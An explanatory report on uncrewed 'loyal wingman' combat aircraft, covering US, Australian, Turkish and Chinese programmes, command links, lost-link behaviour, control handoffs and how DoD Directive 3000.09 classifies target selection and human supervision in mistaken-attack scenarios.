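# Piloted Aircraft Commanding Autonomous Wingmen: Control, Human Supervision and Accountability for Mistaken Attacks

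## What uncrewed wingmen are and how far they have come

An uncrewed wingman is a combat aircraft with no one aboard that flies with a crewed aircraft and takes tasks from its pilot. The US Air Force calls it a Collaborative Combat Aircraft, or CCA, and manufacturers and journalists often call it a "loyal wingman". Manned-unmanned teaming is the wider practice of using crewed and uncrewed aircraft on one mission while a person directs the uncrewed ones. The wingmen now entering production in the United States are jets that carry air-to-air missiles and are smaller and much cheaper than a fighter. Air forces want them to carry extra weapons and sensors, and to fly first into airspace where a commander would hesitate to send a pilot. Outsiders know about them from test flights, exercises and simulators, not from combat.

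### What a wingman does

The smallest unit of fighters is usually a pair, a flight lead and a wingman. The lead plans the sortie, navigates, talks to controllers, decides whether to attack and divides up the targets. The wingman holds a set position, searches the part of the sky the lead cannot watch, and attacks what the lead assigns. Pilots call this mutual support, and either aircraft may have to turn and defend the other. The pilots can do much of this with little talking because they learned the same tactics and attended the same briefing. The wingman is also a check on the lead. A wingman who suspects that a supposedly hostile radar contact is an airliner can say so on the radio and hold fire.

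An uncrewed wingman can still do some of this. Its sensors search, its software can hold formation, and it fires missiles on command. The lead can also send it ahead into danger, risking money rather than a life. But the lead loses a second pilot's judgement. Engineers can program the aircraft to report low confidence in a track (a detected object that sensors follow over time, with an identity attached to it), but no one on board knows what the mission is for or can doubt the order. Somebody also has to write into software beforehand, or send over a data link, whatever the two pilots once shared through training. A human pilot who fires at the wrong aircraft has to answer for the shot, at least in part, but no court can try an uncrewed aircraft, so the supervising pilot, who directs it while flying another jet, cannot share the blame with it.

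### Reapers, missiles and swarms

An uncrewed wingman receives a task order, a high-level instruction such as "patrol this area", instead of steering commands. Software on board turns the task into tactics and manoeuvres. Engineers call this software mission autonomy to distinguish it from the flight software that keeps the aircraft stable. By contrast, a crew on the ground flies the MQ-9 Reaper, the best-known armed drone, over a satellite link. One person pilots and another operates the sensors, and together they find the target, aim and fire.

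The difference matters when weighing the evidence, because the long combat record belongs to the Reaper, which remote crews fly. According to Defense Daily's *USAF Discussing CCA, Increment 2 Attributes*, the Air Force chief of staff, General Kenneth Wilsbach, told Congress in May 2026 that Reapers had made far more strikes than any other aircraft in that year's operations against Iran. The Air Force has also lost at least 45 of them in the Middle East. Those figures show little about how a fighter pilot would manage a wingman that flies itself.

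An uncrewed wingman can patrol, take a new task, hold its fire and come home. A guided missile also flies itself, and many have a seeker that homes on the target without help, but a missile makes one short flight towards a target that a person or another system chose before or soon after launch, and is destroyed at the end. A wingman also carries missiles, so its attacks involve two stages of automation, the aircraft's until release and the missile's afterwards, and a mistake can occur in either.

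In a swarm, many vehicles coordinate mainly with one another. The operator gives an order to the group and may not know which member will carry out which part. A pilot, by contrast, can address a wingman individually. But a pilot who gives four wingmen a single order and lets them divide the work is directing something close to a small swarm. How many aircraft one pilot can direct is still an open question.

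### From drone video to armed jets

Manned-unmanned teaming began modestly in the 2000s, when the US Army equipped some of its Apache attack helicopters to receive live video from drones, so that crews could see a target before flying within range of it. A 2002 NATO standard, STANAG 4586, divided such teaming into five levels. At level 1 a crew receives the drone's data indirectly, and at level 2 directly. At level 3 the crew also controls the camera or other payload, at level 4 it controls the flight, and at level 5 it can launch and land the drone too. A later Apache, the AH-64E, reached level 4. All five levels measure how much of the drone's work a person can take over, but not how much the drone does unaided, which is what matters most in a wingman.

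Skyborg, a US Air Force research programme, set out to build autonomy software that could move from one airframe to another, and in 2021 its engineers flew the software on two types of drone. The idea of portable autonomy software has outlasted the programme. In Australia, Boeing designed the MQ-28 Ghost Bat as an uncrewed wingman from the start. It first flew on 27 February 2021 and has a detachable nose so that ground crews can swap sensor sets.

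### The American programme in December 2026

On 17 June 2026 the US Air Force awarded production contracts for its first two types of wingman, General Atomics' FQ-42A and Anduril's FQ-44A. Their prototypes, the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A, first flew in August and October 2025. In September the service named the two aircraft Vengeance and Fury. Military Times reported that the Air Force would not disclose the value of the contracts or how many aircraft each company will build.

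The Air Force is buying the mission autonomy software separately from the aircraft. Six companies are in a six-year pool, and the service picked three of them (Anduril, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI) for the first of two six-month rounds of competition. It plans to name one main supplier by summer 2027 and will pay the full licence fee only for software that meets the needs of the people who fly with it. A government-owned architecture lets the Air Force move software between aircraft, much as Skyborg's engineers had wanted. One company may therefore build a wingman while another writes the software that chooses its tactics, so an inquiry into a mistaken attack might need to question both.

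Published figures for the planned fleet vary with the date and the aircraft counted. In June the Air Force Secretary, Troy Meink, spoke of more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade. In September he raised the target to at least 500 in service by 2032, and AVweb's *Air Force Plans 500 Autonomous Fighters By 2032* gives the eventual total as about 1,000. MeriTalk's *Air Force Plans to Field 1,000 Autonomous Aircraft by 2032* gives a higher figure for 2032 because half of its total are Massed Modular Aircraft, a separate family of cheaper drones meant to succeed the Reaper.

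Money may be a bigger obstacle than factory capacity. Defense Daily reported that Anduril alone aims to build 150 wingmen a year, at an estimated $20 million each before mission equipment. That is about a fifth of the price of a modern stealth fighter, according to AVweb's comparisons. For fiscal 2027 the Air Force asked Congress for $996.5 million to begin buying wingmen and about $1.37 billion for further research and development. Military Times' *Vengeance and Fury* (2026) gives the total as $2.37 billion. A further $150 million would go towards purchases the year after. At $20 million each, the fiscal 2027 purchase money would buy about fifty aircraft at most, a tenth of the 2032 goal.

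Congress had not approved even that when Meink spoke in September, so the target of 500 is best read as an intention. A stopgap law was to hold spending largely at the previous year's level until 11 December, and the House had passed a defence bill that would cut the programme's research money by nearly $137 million, according to MeriTalk's *Air Force Tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft in Operational Exercise*. Indian Defense News' *Collaborative Combat Aircraft History* (2026) reports that General Atomics is paying for part of its early production itself.

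Both types have now fired a missile. In July 2026 a YFQ-44A launched an AIM-120, the standard American medium-range air-to-air missile, from under its wing. In November a YFQ-42A launched one from an internal bay, which keeps the weapon from adding to the aircraft's radar signature. Before the November shot, engineers used flights with inert weapons to check the aircraft's handling and its response to operator commands. Both firings took place over the Mojave Desert against a "digital target" (one that existed only as data), as DefenseScoop reported in *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026).

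Such a shot can show that a missile separates cleanly and that the links from target data to launch command to release work in the air. Military Times described the July test, which used an inert missile, as an "end-to-end, beyond-line-of-sight strike". But there was no real aircraft to detect or mistake for another, and a mistaken attack would be expected to begin with an error in identification. Neither outlet reported who gave the order to fire, or from where.

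The first production batch is for air-to-air combat only. Wilsbach said in September that the Air Force had not decided whether the next batch should attack ground targets. For now, then, the mistake to worry about is taking a friendly or civil aircraft for an enemy.

Official descriptions leave unclear how independent these aircraft are. Meink calls them "autonomous fighters". Pacific Air Forces' *MQ-28 Ghost Bat to Join Allied Forces in Exercise Valiant Shield 2026* describes the same class of aircraft as semi-autonomous, with a person "in the loop for all critical decisions", but does not list those decisions.

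The Experimental Operations Unit, a squadron-sized group at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, is responsible for learning to operate the wingmen. Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026) reports that the unit practised refuelling, loading and relaunching YFQ-44As in a July exercise at nearby Creech, and flew them near crewed aircraft in simulated scenarios. An F-22 pilot had already controlled an uncrewed jet, General Atomics' MQ-20 Avenger, over a military range in Nevada in October 2025.

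The larger trial is Emerald Flag, an exercise in Florida that concentrates on networks and command. On 3 December 2026, Trevithick and Altman reported in *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (2026) that two aircraft of each type had flown there from Creech, roughly 1,785 miles away. Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, the unit's director of operations, had said in September that this would be the programme's first live run of the whole chain alongside older and newer fighters on an offensive mission. He hoped it would build trust, and he also wanted to check basic functions, such as whether the radio and the button that marks a target work properly.

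No results were public by that date. An Air Force spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the service would not discuss its desired outcomes in advance and would release "limited details" afterwards. Outsiders will therefore have no published standard for judging the results.

### Australia, Turkey, China and Europe

Australia has shown more in public than the United States. On 8 December 2025, an MQ-28 destroyed a real target drone with an AIM-120. A crewed Super Hornet flew in formation with the MQ-28 and tracked the target. An operator aboard an E-7 Wedgetail radar aircraft gave permission to engage, and the MQ-28 fired and sent the missile guidance updates in flight. Colin Miller of Boeing said the operator gave only four major commands: take off, fly a patrol, commit to the intercept, and arm and fire. The following summer, the MQ-28 joined American and allied aircraft in the Pacific exercise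 Valiant Shield. According to Boeing in AVweb's *Boeing MQ-28 Flies With U.S. Air Force In Indo-Pacific Exercise*, the lessons concerned deployment and upkeep as much as fighting. Australia expects an operational capability in 2028.

In late November 2025, Turkey's Kızılelma, a jet from the drone maker Baykar, became the first uncrewed aircraft to destroy an aerial target with a missile fired from beyond visual range. Analysts often class it as an uncrewed fighter that can also work alone, rather than a cheap companion for a crewed one. The shot is good evidence that the aircraft can fight, but weaker evidence that a pilot in another cockpit could direct it during a battle.

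China has displayed much more than it has demonstrated. At the Beijing parade in September 2025, its armed forces showed four new stealthy uncrewed designs, two of them about the size of a J-10 fighter. Parade vehicles indicate what a country wants to build, but they may be mock-ups. There is firmer evidence for the GJ-11, a flying-wing drone that appears in flight beside a crewed J-20 in a Chinese air force film from November 2025, although the film does not establish who was controlling what. China has also built a two-seat J-20, and Chinese media have shown a concept in which it controls GJ-11s. Outside analysts expect the second crew member to manage the drones and reduce the pilot's workload, an option not available in the single-seat F-22 or F-35.

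In Europe, most activity is still preparation, and none of the examples here is a demonstrated flight. Newdick (2026), in *How The USAF Is Preparing For European Allies To Join The Collaborative Combat Aircraft Club*, reports growing allied interest and American efforts to make different future wingmen work together. Dutch personnel attended the July exercise at Creech, and the Netherlands and the United States are working on common open designs. General Atomics has announced plans to build variants of its aircraft in Germany, according to Indian Defense News. Airbus showed a full-size model of a wingman in Berlin in 2024.

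### What "responsible" can mean

The Australian firing involved two crewed aircraft and one uncrewed aircraft. If the missile had hit an airliner, asking who was responsible would have raised several questions, which a simpler accident can illustrate. Suppose a bus rolls into a parked car because its brakes fail. The driver did nothing wrong but is causally responsible, because the driver's actions helped cause the damage. A mechanic who signed for a brake check without doing it is morally responsible, because it is fair to blame someone who knew better and could have acted otherwise. Legal responsibility depends on a rule, and the mechanic bears it if the law required the check. Liability is exposure to a particular legal consequence, such as damages or prison, and it can fall on the blameless. The bus company, for example, may have to pay for the car simply because it employs the mechanic.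 Accountability is the duty to explain an act to someone with the power to judge it and impose consequences. The depot manager has that duty when the transport regulator, who can suspend the depot's licence, asks why an unchecked bus left the yard.

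## How a pilot's order becomes a wingman's action

An investigator of a mistaken attack would have to compare what the pilot meant, what the aircraft received and what its software did. The US Navy tested a simple order in December 2025 over a California sea range. According to Southern Maryland News Net's *U.S. Navy Demonstrates AI-Enabled Autonomy for Future Collaborative Combat Aircraft*, a virtual F/A-18 fighter directed two real BQM-177A target drones to defend patrol stations. When two simulated enemy aircraft moved towards the stations, the drones responded as their task required, out of sight of any remote operator.

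Suppose the pilot of a real fighter gives a similar order, telling one wingman to patrol a block of sky forty miles ahead and intercept any hostile aircraft that enters it.

### From the cockpit to the wingman and back

The pilot first uses a screen to select an aircraft, a task and a location. In early trials the screen was usually a tablet. TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission* reports that Michael Atwood of General Atomics, who had flown a jet while using one, found it "really hard to fly the airplane" and think about a second aircraft too. John Clark, then head of Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works, thought tablets might be the fastest way to begin experimenting but not the final design. A busy pilot can tap the wrong symbol or draw the patrol area a few miles off. A missing menu option is harder to notice. If the menu offers "patrol" and "intercept"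 but no way to add "keep clear of the airliner route", the pilot cannot include that restriction in the order.

The fighter's radio then sends the order as a data message. The message can be short because it needs little more than the aircraft's name, the task, the corners of the area, and limits on height and time. A Reaper, by contrast, needs a continuous high-bandwidth connection. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, one round-the-clock patrol by such drones needs a staff of about 200.

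Jamming or terrain can still block a short message. The wingman should acknowledge the order, but the acknowledgement can get lost too, and a pilot who hears nothing cannot tell whether the wingman missed the order or is already carrying it out. Network engineers commonly number each message so that the sender can repeat it without the receiver acting on it twice. Numbering does not help if the lost message was a cancellation, and the wingman then keeps carrying out an order that the pilot believes is cancelled.

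Mission autonomy software now has to turn the order into rules it can compute. "Intercept any hostile aircraft that enters" requires a test for "hostile", an exact boundary and a limit on how far to chase. The order supplies some of these, and the rest come from settings that programmers or mission planners chose before take-off. The pilot may not have those settings in mind. If a hostile aircraft flies along the edge of the block without crossing it, a human wingman would probably ask what to do, but the software applies its boundary rule even if the pilot would have wanted something else.

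The wingman may also act on different information from the pilot's. David Alexander, president of General Atomics Aeronautical Systems, said of one test that the software could use the drone's own sensors "to make independent decisions", according to SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots*. For example, a drone's radar might detect two aircraft where the pilot's display shows one.

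Next the software picks a manoeuvre. It might have the wingman fly an oval pattern, wait at the back of the block with its radar off, or climb to give its missiles more range. The pilot sees only the result, so if the wingman turns away from an approaching aircraft, the pilot may not know whether this is a tactic, a way to save fuel or a fault. Air & Space Forces Magazine calls such software's behaviour "logical, but not always predictable". If the software is given several tasks, it may choose their order and leave some undone.

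The flight software checks each requested manoeuvre against the aircraft's limits and refuses, for example, a turn that would stall it. In the Navy's trials, Kratos updated the flight software's control laws and Shield AI supplied the mission autonomy, a product called Hivemind (Shield AI, 2025). The two layers have to exchange information. If mission autonomy requests a seven-g turn and the flight software allows only five, the wingman comes out of the turn wide and late, and the rest of the plan no longer fits unless mission autonomy accounts for the change. The limits also protect only the aircraft, so a turn well within them can still put the wingman in a firing position behind an airliner.

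Finally, the wingman reports its position, fuel, weapons, tracks and progress. At 500 knots an aircraft covers about 1.3 kilometres in five seconds, so the position in a report that arrives five seconds late can be off by that much. Two aircraft flying head-on at that speed close twice that distance in the same time. How the display summarises the report matters as much as the delay. "On task" could mean the wingman is circling in empty sky or turning towards a target. Designers can send more detail, but the pilot then has more to read while flying.

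### What the NATO levels measure

The five levels of STANAG 4586, which run from receiving a drone's data indirectly to launching and landing it, describe only part of this process. NATO wrote the standard so that control stations and drones from different countries could work together, and it specifies the messages that pass between them. A level therefore describes what one station can do with one drone. The same wingman could be at level 5 for the ground crew that launches it, level 4 for a fighter pilot who directs its flight and level 2 for an army unit that only watches its video.

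Drones under the same level of control can differ in autonomy. A helicopter crew that steers a drone turn by turn has level 4 control, and so does a fighter pilot who sends one patrol order and leaves the flying to software.

The Mitchell Institute, an American air power think tank, proposed another scale in Air & Space Forces Magazine to measure how much the software decides. It grades an aircraft separately for basic flying and navigation, for mission tasks such as using sensors and weapons, and for working with other aircraft. Each grade runs from 1 (low automation) to 5 (fully autonomous). Up to level 3, the aircraft follows predetermined rules. At levels 4 ("semi-autonomous") and 5, it works out for itself how to reach a goal, but a level 5 aircraft copes better with surprises and needs less direction. A wingman could score 5 for flying and 2 for mission tasks, a combination that NATO's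 levels cannot represent.

Both scales have a level 4, but the meanings are unrelated. Level 4 means that the pilot can direct the aircraft's flight on one scale and that the aircraft can plan its own flight on the other. If an accident report gave only the number, readers could not tell which was meant.

### One airframe, several software suppliers

The US Air Force's portable software relies on the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a government-owned architecture that ExecutiveGov describes as an attempt to set a universal standard for mission autonomy. The idea is similar to how phones from different makers can run the same app. The aircraft supplies data and the software sends back requests, both in agreed forms, so neither the aircraft maker nor the software maker has to redesign its product around the other's.

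In February 2026 the Air Force announced that it had put RTX Collins software on General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Shield AI's on Anduril's YFQ-44A. The service took this as proof that "mission software can be decoupled from specific vehicle hardware" (quoted in Defense One's *Flight tests validate mix-and-match approach to robot-wingman autonomy*, 2026). The pairings are good evidence that one company's software can direct another company's aircraft, but weaker evidence that suppliers are interchangeable, because each aircraft had different software. Running both products on the same airframe with identical orders would test interchangeability directly.

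Such a test would probably show differences between suppliers' software. A-GRA can require every supplier to accept an order to patrol, but one company's software might chase an intruder for fifty miles while another's turned back at the boundary. Some difference is intended, because the Air Force wants suppliers to compete on tactics. A pilot would therefore need to know which software is on board as well as which aircraft it is.

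How a wingman carries out an order also depends on its software version. Shield AI (2026) presents it as an advantage that the Air Force can upgrade the software without redesigning the aircraft. Engineers could correct a dangerous fault across the fleet quickly, but they could also spread a new one just as fast. UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time* reports that the company expects the Air Force will eventually fly a sortie, update the software overnight and fly again the next day. What a pilot learned on Monday about how the wingman interprets "patrol" might then be wrong by Tuesday. After a mistaken attack, investigators would need the exact version that flew, because tests of an earlier one would be only partial evidence.

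A common format also doesn't guarantee that the sender and receiver give the data the same meaning. In 1999 NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter even though thruster data passed from one team's software to another's intact and in the right place. The loss occurred because the first team's software supplied the data in imperial units and the second's treated them as metric, although the written specification called for metric.

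### The F-22 and formation flights

The Air Force chose the F-22, a single-seat stealth fighter, as the first aircraft from which its pilots will direct autonomous wingmen. In the October 2025 flight over Nevada, an F-22 pilot flew a hypothetical mission and used a tablet to direct an MQ-20 Avenger, an older jet drone that General Atomics uses as a stand-in for newer wingmen. L3Harris supplied a radio for each aircraft. General Atomics said it had paid for the event and called it an internal demonstration, while Lockheed Martin told TWZ that its Skunk Works had "led and orchestrated" it. Lockheed Martin (2025) announced that the pilot had sent "control directions" through an open interface, but the company did not name the drone.

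A pilot alone in an F-22 sent orders to a jet drone during a flight, and the drone responded. According to Breaking Defense's *In a first, F-22 pilot controls wingman drone from cockpit* (2025), General Atomics described this as the first known demonstration of its kind for the F-22. TWZ cautions that outsiders don't know what the Air Force had already tried in secret.

More is public about the orders in a second F-22 flight with an MQ-20, at Edwards Air Force Base in California in February 2026. Stickney's *U.S. Air Force Demonstrates F-22 and MQ-20 Avenger Manned-Unmanned Teaming* lists orders to fly to waypoints, patrol and engage an airborne threat, though the engagement was simulated. The pilot sent the orders through Bashi, an Autonodyne interface that SlashGear treats as an answer to the trouble with tablets. That is generous, because the pilot must still divide attention between flying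 the fighter and using the interface, even if it is better than a tablet. In May, General Atomics announced that an F-35 had controlled an MQ-20 through a satellite link in low Earth orbit, according to MOAA's *Air Force Puts Afterburners on Drone Wingman Development*.

Crewed fighters first flew alongside the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A in the summer of 2026, but according to Centrum.cz's *Anduril a F-22 Raptor*, the fighter pilots did not control them. That changed in early October, when an F-22 pilot directed a single YFQ-44A in flight. According to the Air Force's account in Stassis (2026), *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, the pilot acted as an airborne "quarterback", giving high-level directives that the wingman's software turned into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks.

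The Air Force did not disclose the manoeuvres, the combat tasks or the software, according to Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*. Shield AI said in November that its Hivemind software had carried out the pilot's directives. Without a list of the orders and the manoeuvres that followed, outsiders cannot judge how often the wingman did what the pilot meant. The flight was still an advance, because the wingman was a type the Air Force is buying.

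On 26 October several wingmen, again using Hivemind, flew in formation and practised tactics against aircraft beyond visual range. Stassis (2026), in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*, reports this as a first for the programme. UA.News notes that Shield AI did not specify how many aircraft flew or which models. Defense Daily's *Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says* reports that this test was separate from the F-22 flight, and the company's description does not mention a fighter pilot commanding the formation. The test is evidence that wingmen can coordinate with one another, which is a different skill from obeying a pilot.

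The Navy's December test used two real drones, but their leader and enemies were virtual. In the October flight, a real F-22 led one wingman in simulated combat. None of these flights had one fighter pilot directing several real wingmen against real opposing aircraft.

### When the link fails

A Reaper that loses its link follows a fixed routine. In one example from Air & Space Forces Magazine, a drone flies a triangular pattern until it nears minimum fuel, then returns to base. An autonomous wingman can plan for itself, so someone has to decide in advance how much of that ability it may use when it loses its link.

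A wingman that loses its link could fly home. This is the easiest behaviour to predict, which matters to friendly air defence crews who will see an aircraft approaching and get no answer from it. But an enemy who can jam the link could then force wingmen to leave by jamming alone. The wingman could instead hold its position and wait for the link to recover, though this uses fuel and keeps it circling where an enemy can find it.

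Continuing the task after the link fails gets the most use out of the aircraft, and militaries want autonomy largely because they expect jamming. But continuing also carries the greatest risk of a mistaken attack. Suppose the pilot in the example has allowed the wingman to attack hostile aircraft inside the block, and the link then fails. A damaged friendly fighter that cannot identify itself electronically turns for home through the same block. The pilot knows the fighter is friendly but cannot send that information to the wingman.

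A planner could reduce that danger by separating the task from the permission to attack, so that the wingman might keep patrolling and recording what it detects after the permission lapses. The planner would still have to decide how long the link can be silent before it counts as failed. A two-second limit would make the wingman abandon tasks whenever a turn blocked its antenna, but with a thirty-second limit it could fly nearly eight kilometres under an order that the pilot had already tried to cancel. Links can also fail in one direction, so that the wingman receives orders but the pilot receives no reports, or the reverse.

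Once a missile is in the air, it is too late to cancel the wingman's permission to fire. In the Australian firing, the MQ-28 itself guided the missile, so losing contact with the operator on the E-7 after launch would not by itself have stopped the attack.

In *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, the U.S. Air Force reserves the decision to release a weapon for a human operator who "maintains command and control of the platform at all times". No radio link can guarantee constant control. The promise is easier to defend if it means that a wingman out of contact does only what a person chose for it beforehand. On that reading, the lost-link setting is itself an order, and whoever chose it, whether pilot, planner or engineer, shares causal responsibility for what the wingman does while out of contact.

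### Who directs the wingman, and from where

The person who sends task orders does not have to be in a fighter. A fighter pilot is close to the wingman and can react within seconds, but must also fly a jet and sees only part of the battle. A radar aircraft such as the E-7 carries console operators who do not have to fly, and its radar covers a wide area. But it is large and valuable, so it has to stay well back, which lengthens the link. A command centre on the ground has the most staff and the broadest view, but it depends on the longest links and may be the last to learn of a sudden change. In August 2026 the Air Force also tested portable ground control stations meant for scattered airfields, according to Centrum.cz.

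*Cockpit or Command Center?*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a trade-off between responding quickly to a local fight and concentrating aircraft where the whole campaign needs them. In its example, F-35s and their wingmen are hunting enemy fighters when a command post learns that an enemy squadron is about to attack an especially valuable aircraft hundreds of miles away. If the command post can direct the wingmen itself, it can send them to help, but the F-35 pilots then continue at greater risk without the wingmen they had counted on.

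CSIS concludes that the mission should determine who controls the wingmen, with the flight leader taking control when seconds matter and the command centre taking it when the mission depends on large numbers of aircraft. This is sensible, though the scenarios are hypothetical and CSIS calls for war games and experiments to test such arrangements. If air forces follow the advice, control of a wingman will sometimes pass between the flight leader and the command centre in mid-flight, often because something has just gone wrong.

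Drone crews already transfer control, commonly when a team near the runway launches a Reaper and passes it to a crew far away. Shield AI reported a successful "control handoff" in its August 2025 flight of a Navy target drone. Because this was a first flight of new software, the term probably meant a transfer from the drone's usual controls to Hivemind rather than from one commander to another.

When one controller hands a wingman to another, the outgoing controller must offer the aircraft, the incoming one must accept it, and the aircraft must take orders from exactly one of them throughout. If the outgoing controller gives up control too soon, nobody is in control. If both still have access, the wingman may receive contradictory orders, and each controller may believe the other is watching it.

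Moving control between consoles can also cause an accident. In 2006, a Predator B, an unarmed relative of the Reaper, was patrolling the US border when its pilot's console locked up and the pilot moved control to a second one. The levers on the two consoles were supposed to be in the same positions, but one on the second console was set to shut off the fuel. The engine stopped when that console took over, and the aircraft crashed near Nogales, Arizona.

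The equivalent of that lever on a wingman could be a software setting. A new controller takes over a task in progress, a patrol area, a lost-link setting and perhaps a permission to attack that someone else gave based on what they could see at the time. Suppose an F-22 pilot who is short of fuel passes a wingman to an operator on an E-7. If the permission passes automatically, the wingman may fire on the authority of a pilot who has left, without the operator knowing that it can. Making the permission lapse until the operator renews it may leave the wingman unable to defend the E-7 for some seconds, but it ensures that the person in control of an armed wingman has knowingly decided that it may attack.

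## Who selects the target: degrees of delegation

US policy classifies a weapon mainly by who or what chooses the target, which is a separate step from permission to attack. A wingman that chooses its own targets can therefore count as an autonomous weapon even if it never fires without a pilot's permission.

### From detection to abort

A pilot can hand over some steps of an air-to-air attack and keep others. The last column of the table applies the rules for a semi-autonomous weapon in the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

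| Step | What happens | May software do it in a semi-autonomous weapon? |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | A sensor picks up an object and starts a track | Yes |
| Identify | A person or program decides what the object is and whose side it is on | Yes |
| Select | One track, or one particular group, becomes the target | No, an operator must do it |
| Authorise | Someone with the power to do so permits the attack | The directive has no separate rule; the rules of engagement govern who may |
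| Release | The missile leaves the aircraft | Yes, including the choice of moment |
| Abort | A person or program calls off the attack | Yes, though operators also need clear ways to switch functions off |

Engagement authority is permission to attack. It may cover one named target, a class of targets, or an area for a set time. Selecting a target is separate from authorising an attack. A pilot can tell a wingman to follow a track and keep a missile ready without permitting it to fire, or can permit attacks on any hostile aircraft and leave the wingman to find one.

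The Air Force has promised that a human operator will decide when a wingman releases a weapon. That promise covers authorisation and release, but the directive's categories depend on who selects the target. A pilot could arguably keep the promise by giving a broad permission that leaves the wingman to select the target.

Automating identification is riskier than it looks. Suppose a pilot knows a distant aircraft only as a symbol that software has labelled "hostile", and attacks whatever carries that label. The pilot makes the final choice, so the weapon counts as semi-autonomous, but the software's label largely determines that choice.

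### The definitions in Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense defines target selection as "the identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement". Once activated, an autonomous weapon system "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon system "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

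An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous weapon "designed to provide operators with the ability to intervene and terminate engagements" before the damage becomes unacceptable, even if the weapon fails. The Phalanx gun on many warships works this way in its automatic mode, finding and firing at incoming missiles by itself while the crew watches and can stop it. A weapon supervised this way is still autonomous rather than semi-autonomous, because its operators have not chosen the targets it fires at.

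The definitions overlap. A weapon is autonomous if it *can* select and engage targets, but semi-autonomous if designers *intend* it to engage only what an operator has selected. A wingman that could choose targets, but whose settings forbid it, seems to fit both. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of Anduril's Altius drone, which can reportedly carry out a whole attack by itself, but which operators have used with a person making the final decision on each target. The directive partly resolves the overlap by requiring the approvals for an autonomous weapon if any of the weapon's modes is meant to work autonomously, even if its crews normally use another mode.

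Officials and journalists more often describe the human's role in terms of a "loop." The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches "human in the loop" to semi-autonomous weapons, "human on the loop" to operator-supervised ones, and "human out of the loop" to full autonomy. These translations are useful, but the directive does not contain the phrases or require a human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* made the same point about the version before 2023.

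In the summer of 2026 a defence official said that, under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, a human operator had always been in the loop when the military used autonomous capabilities, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. That may describe what the military does, but the directive expressly provides for weapons that select and engage targets without further human input. The phrase "in the loop" also does not specify which step the human performs. A pilot might choose the target, or only press a button to approve the software's choice.

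### Five hard cases

If the pilot taps one track and tells the wingman to attack it, the use is semi-autonomous, even if software flies the approach, times the shot and guides the missile. But a track is a computer record of an aircraft, and when two aircraft cross, radar software can attach one's track number to the other. The wingman would then attack the selected track, as ordered, and hit an aircraft that nobody chose. Under the directive, this is an unintended engagement, meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The error does not make the weapon autonomous, because its designers intended it to attack only what the pilot selected.

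If the pilot authorises attacks on any hostile aircraft in a block of sky for ten minutes, the wingman becomes an autonomous weapon, however carefully the pilot defined the block. The directive allows a semi-autonomous weapon to attack a "specific target group", but "hostile aircraft" is a general class of target and does not qualify. If the pilot can watch the wingman and stop an attack in time, the wingman is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon.

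Air defence crews have long worked under similar standing permissions. Under "weapons tight" they may fire only at aircraft they have identified as hostile, and under "weapons free" at any aircraft they have not identified as friendly. Both orders leave selection to whoever is firing, but an airliner with a broken transponder is in far more danger under "weapons free". The directive's categories do not distinguish between these orders, so a pilot who knows only that a wingman is autonomous does not know how certain an identification must be before the wingman fires.

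The pilot could instead order the wingman to attack the four aircraft now crossing the coast. A particular flight of enemy aircraft is one of the directive's examples of a specific target group, so the wingman could choose among the four and still count as semi-autonomous. But the group may not stay together. Just Security describes a drone swarm sent against a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. If the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, it is unclear whether the drones may search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation.

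Aircraft scatter much faster than tanks. Two flying in opposite directions at 500 knots are about 300 kilometres apart after ten minutes. A sensible rule, which the directive does not include, would let the wingman attack only aircraft it has tracked continuously since the pilot selected them. If it loses track of one and later finds a similar aircraft, deciding that the two are the same amounts to a new selection.

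The directive requires weapons to complete engagements within a time and area consistent with commanders' and operators' intentions. Planners must also decide whether a time limit applies to the launch or the hit, because a missile launched in the last seconds of a ten-minute permission will hit after the permission has expired.

The link may fail after the pilot has given the order. If the order named one track, the wingman can continue and remain semi-autonomous, much as a homing missile does after launch. If the order covered any hostile aircraft in the block, the wingman was already autonomous, and now nobody can supervise it. The directive requires that people be able to intervene in an operator-supervised weapon even when the system fails, and it lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure. On a strict reading, a wingman that keeps choosing targets after its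 link fails was never operator-supervised, even though one could argue that the label describes the design.

The first version of the directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to ensure that a weapon with failing communications would not select and attack targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. The 2023 version omits this explicit instruction about lost links, but a semi-autonomous wingman still may not choose new targets, because doing so would make it autonomous.

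The remaining general rule requires a weapon that cannot complete an engagement as intended to end it or get more input from an operator. If the link is dead, the weapon can only end the engagement. This rule would not protect the damaged friendly fighter flying home through the block, because nothing would trigger the wingman's software to stop the attack.

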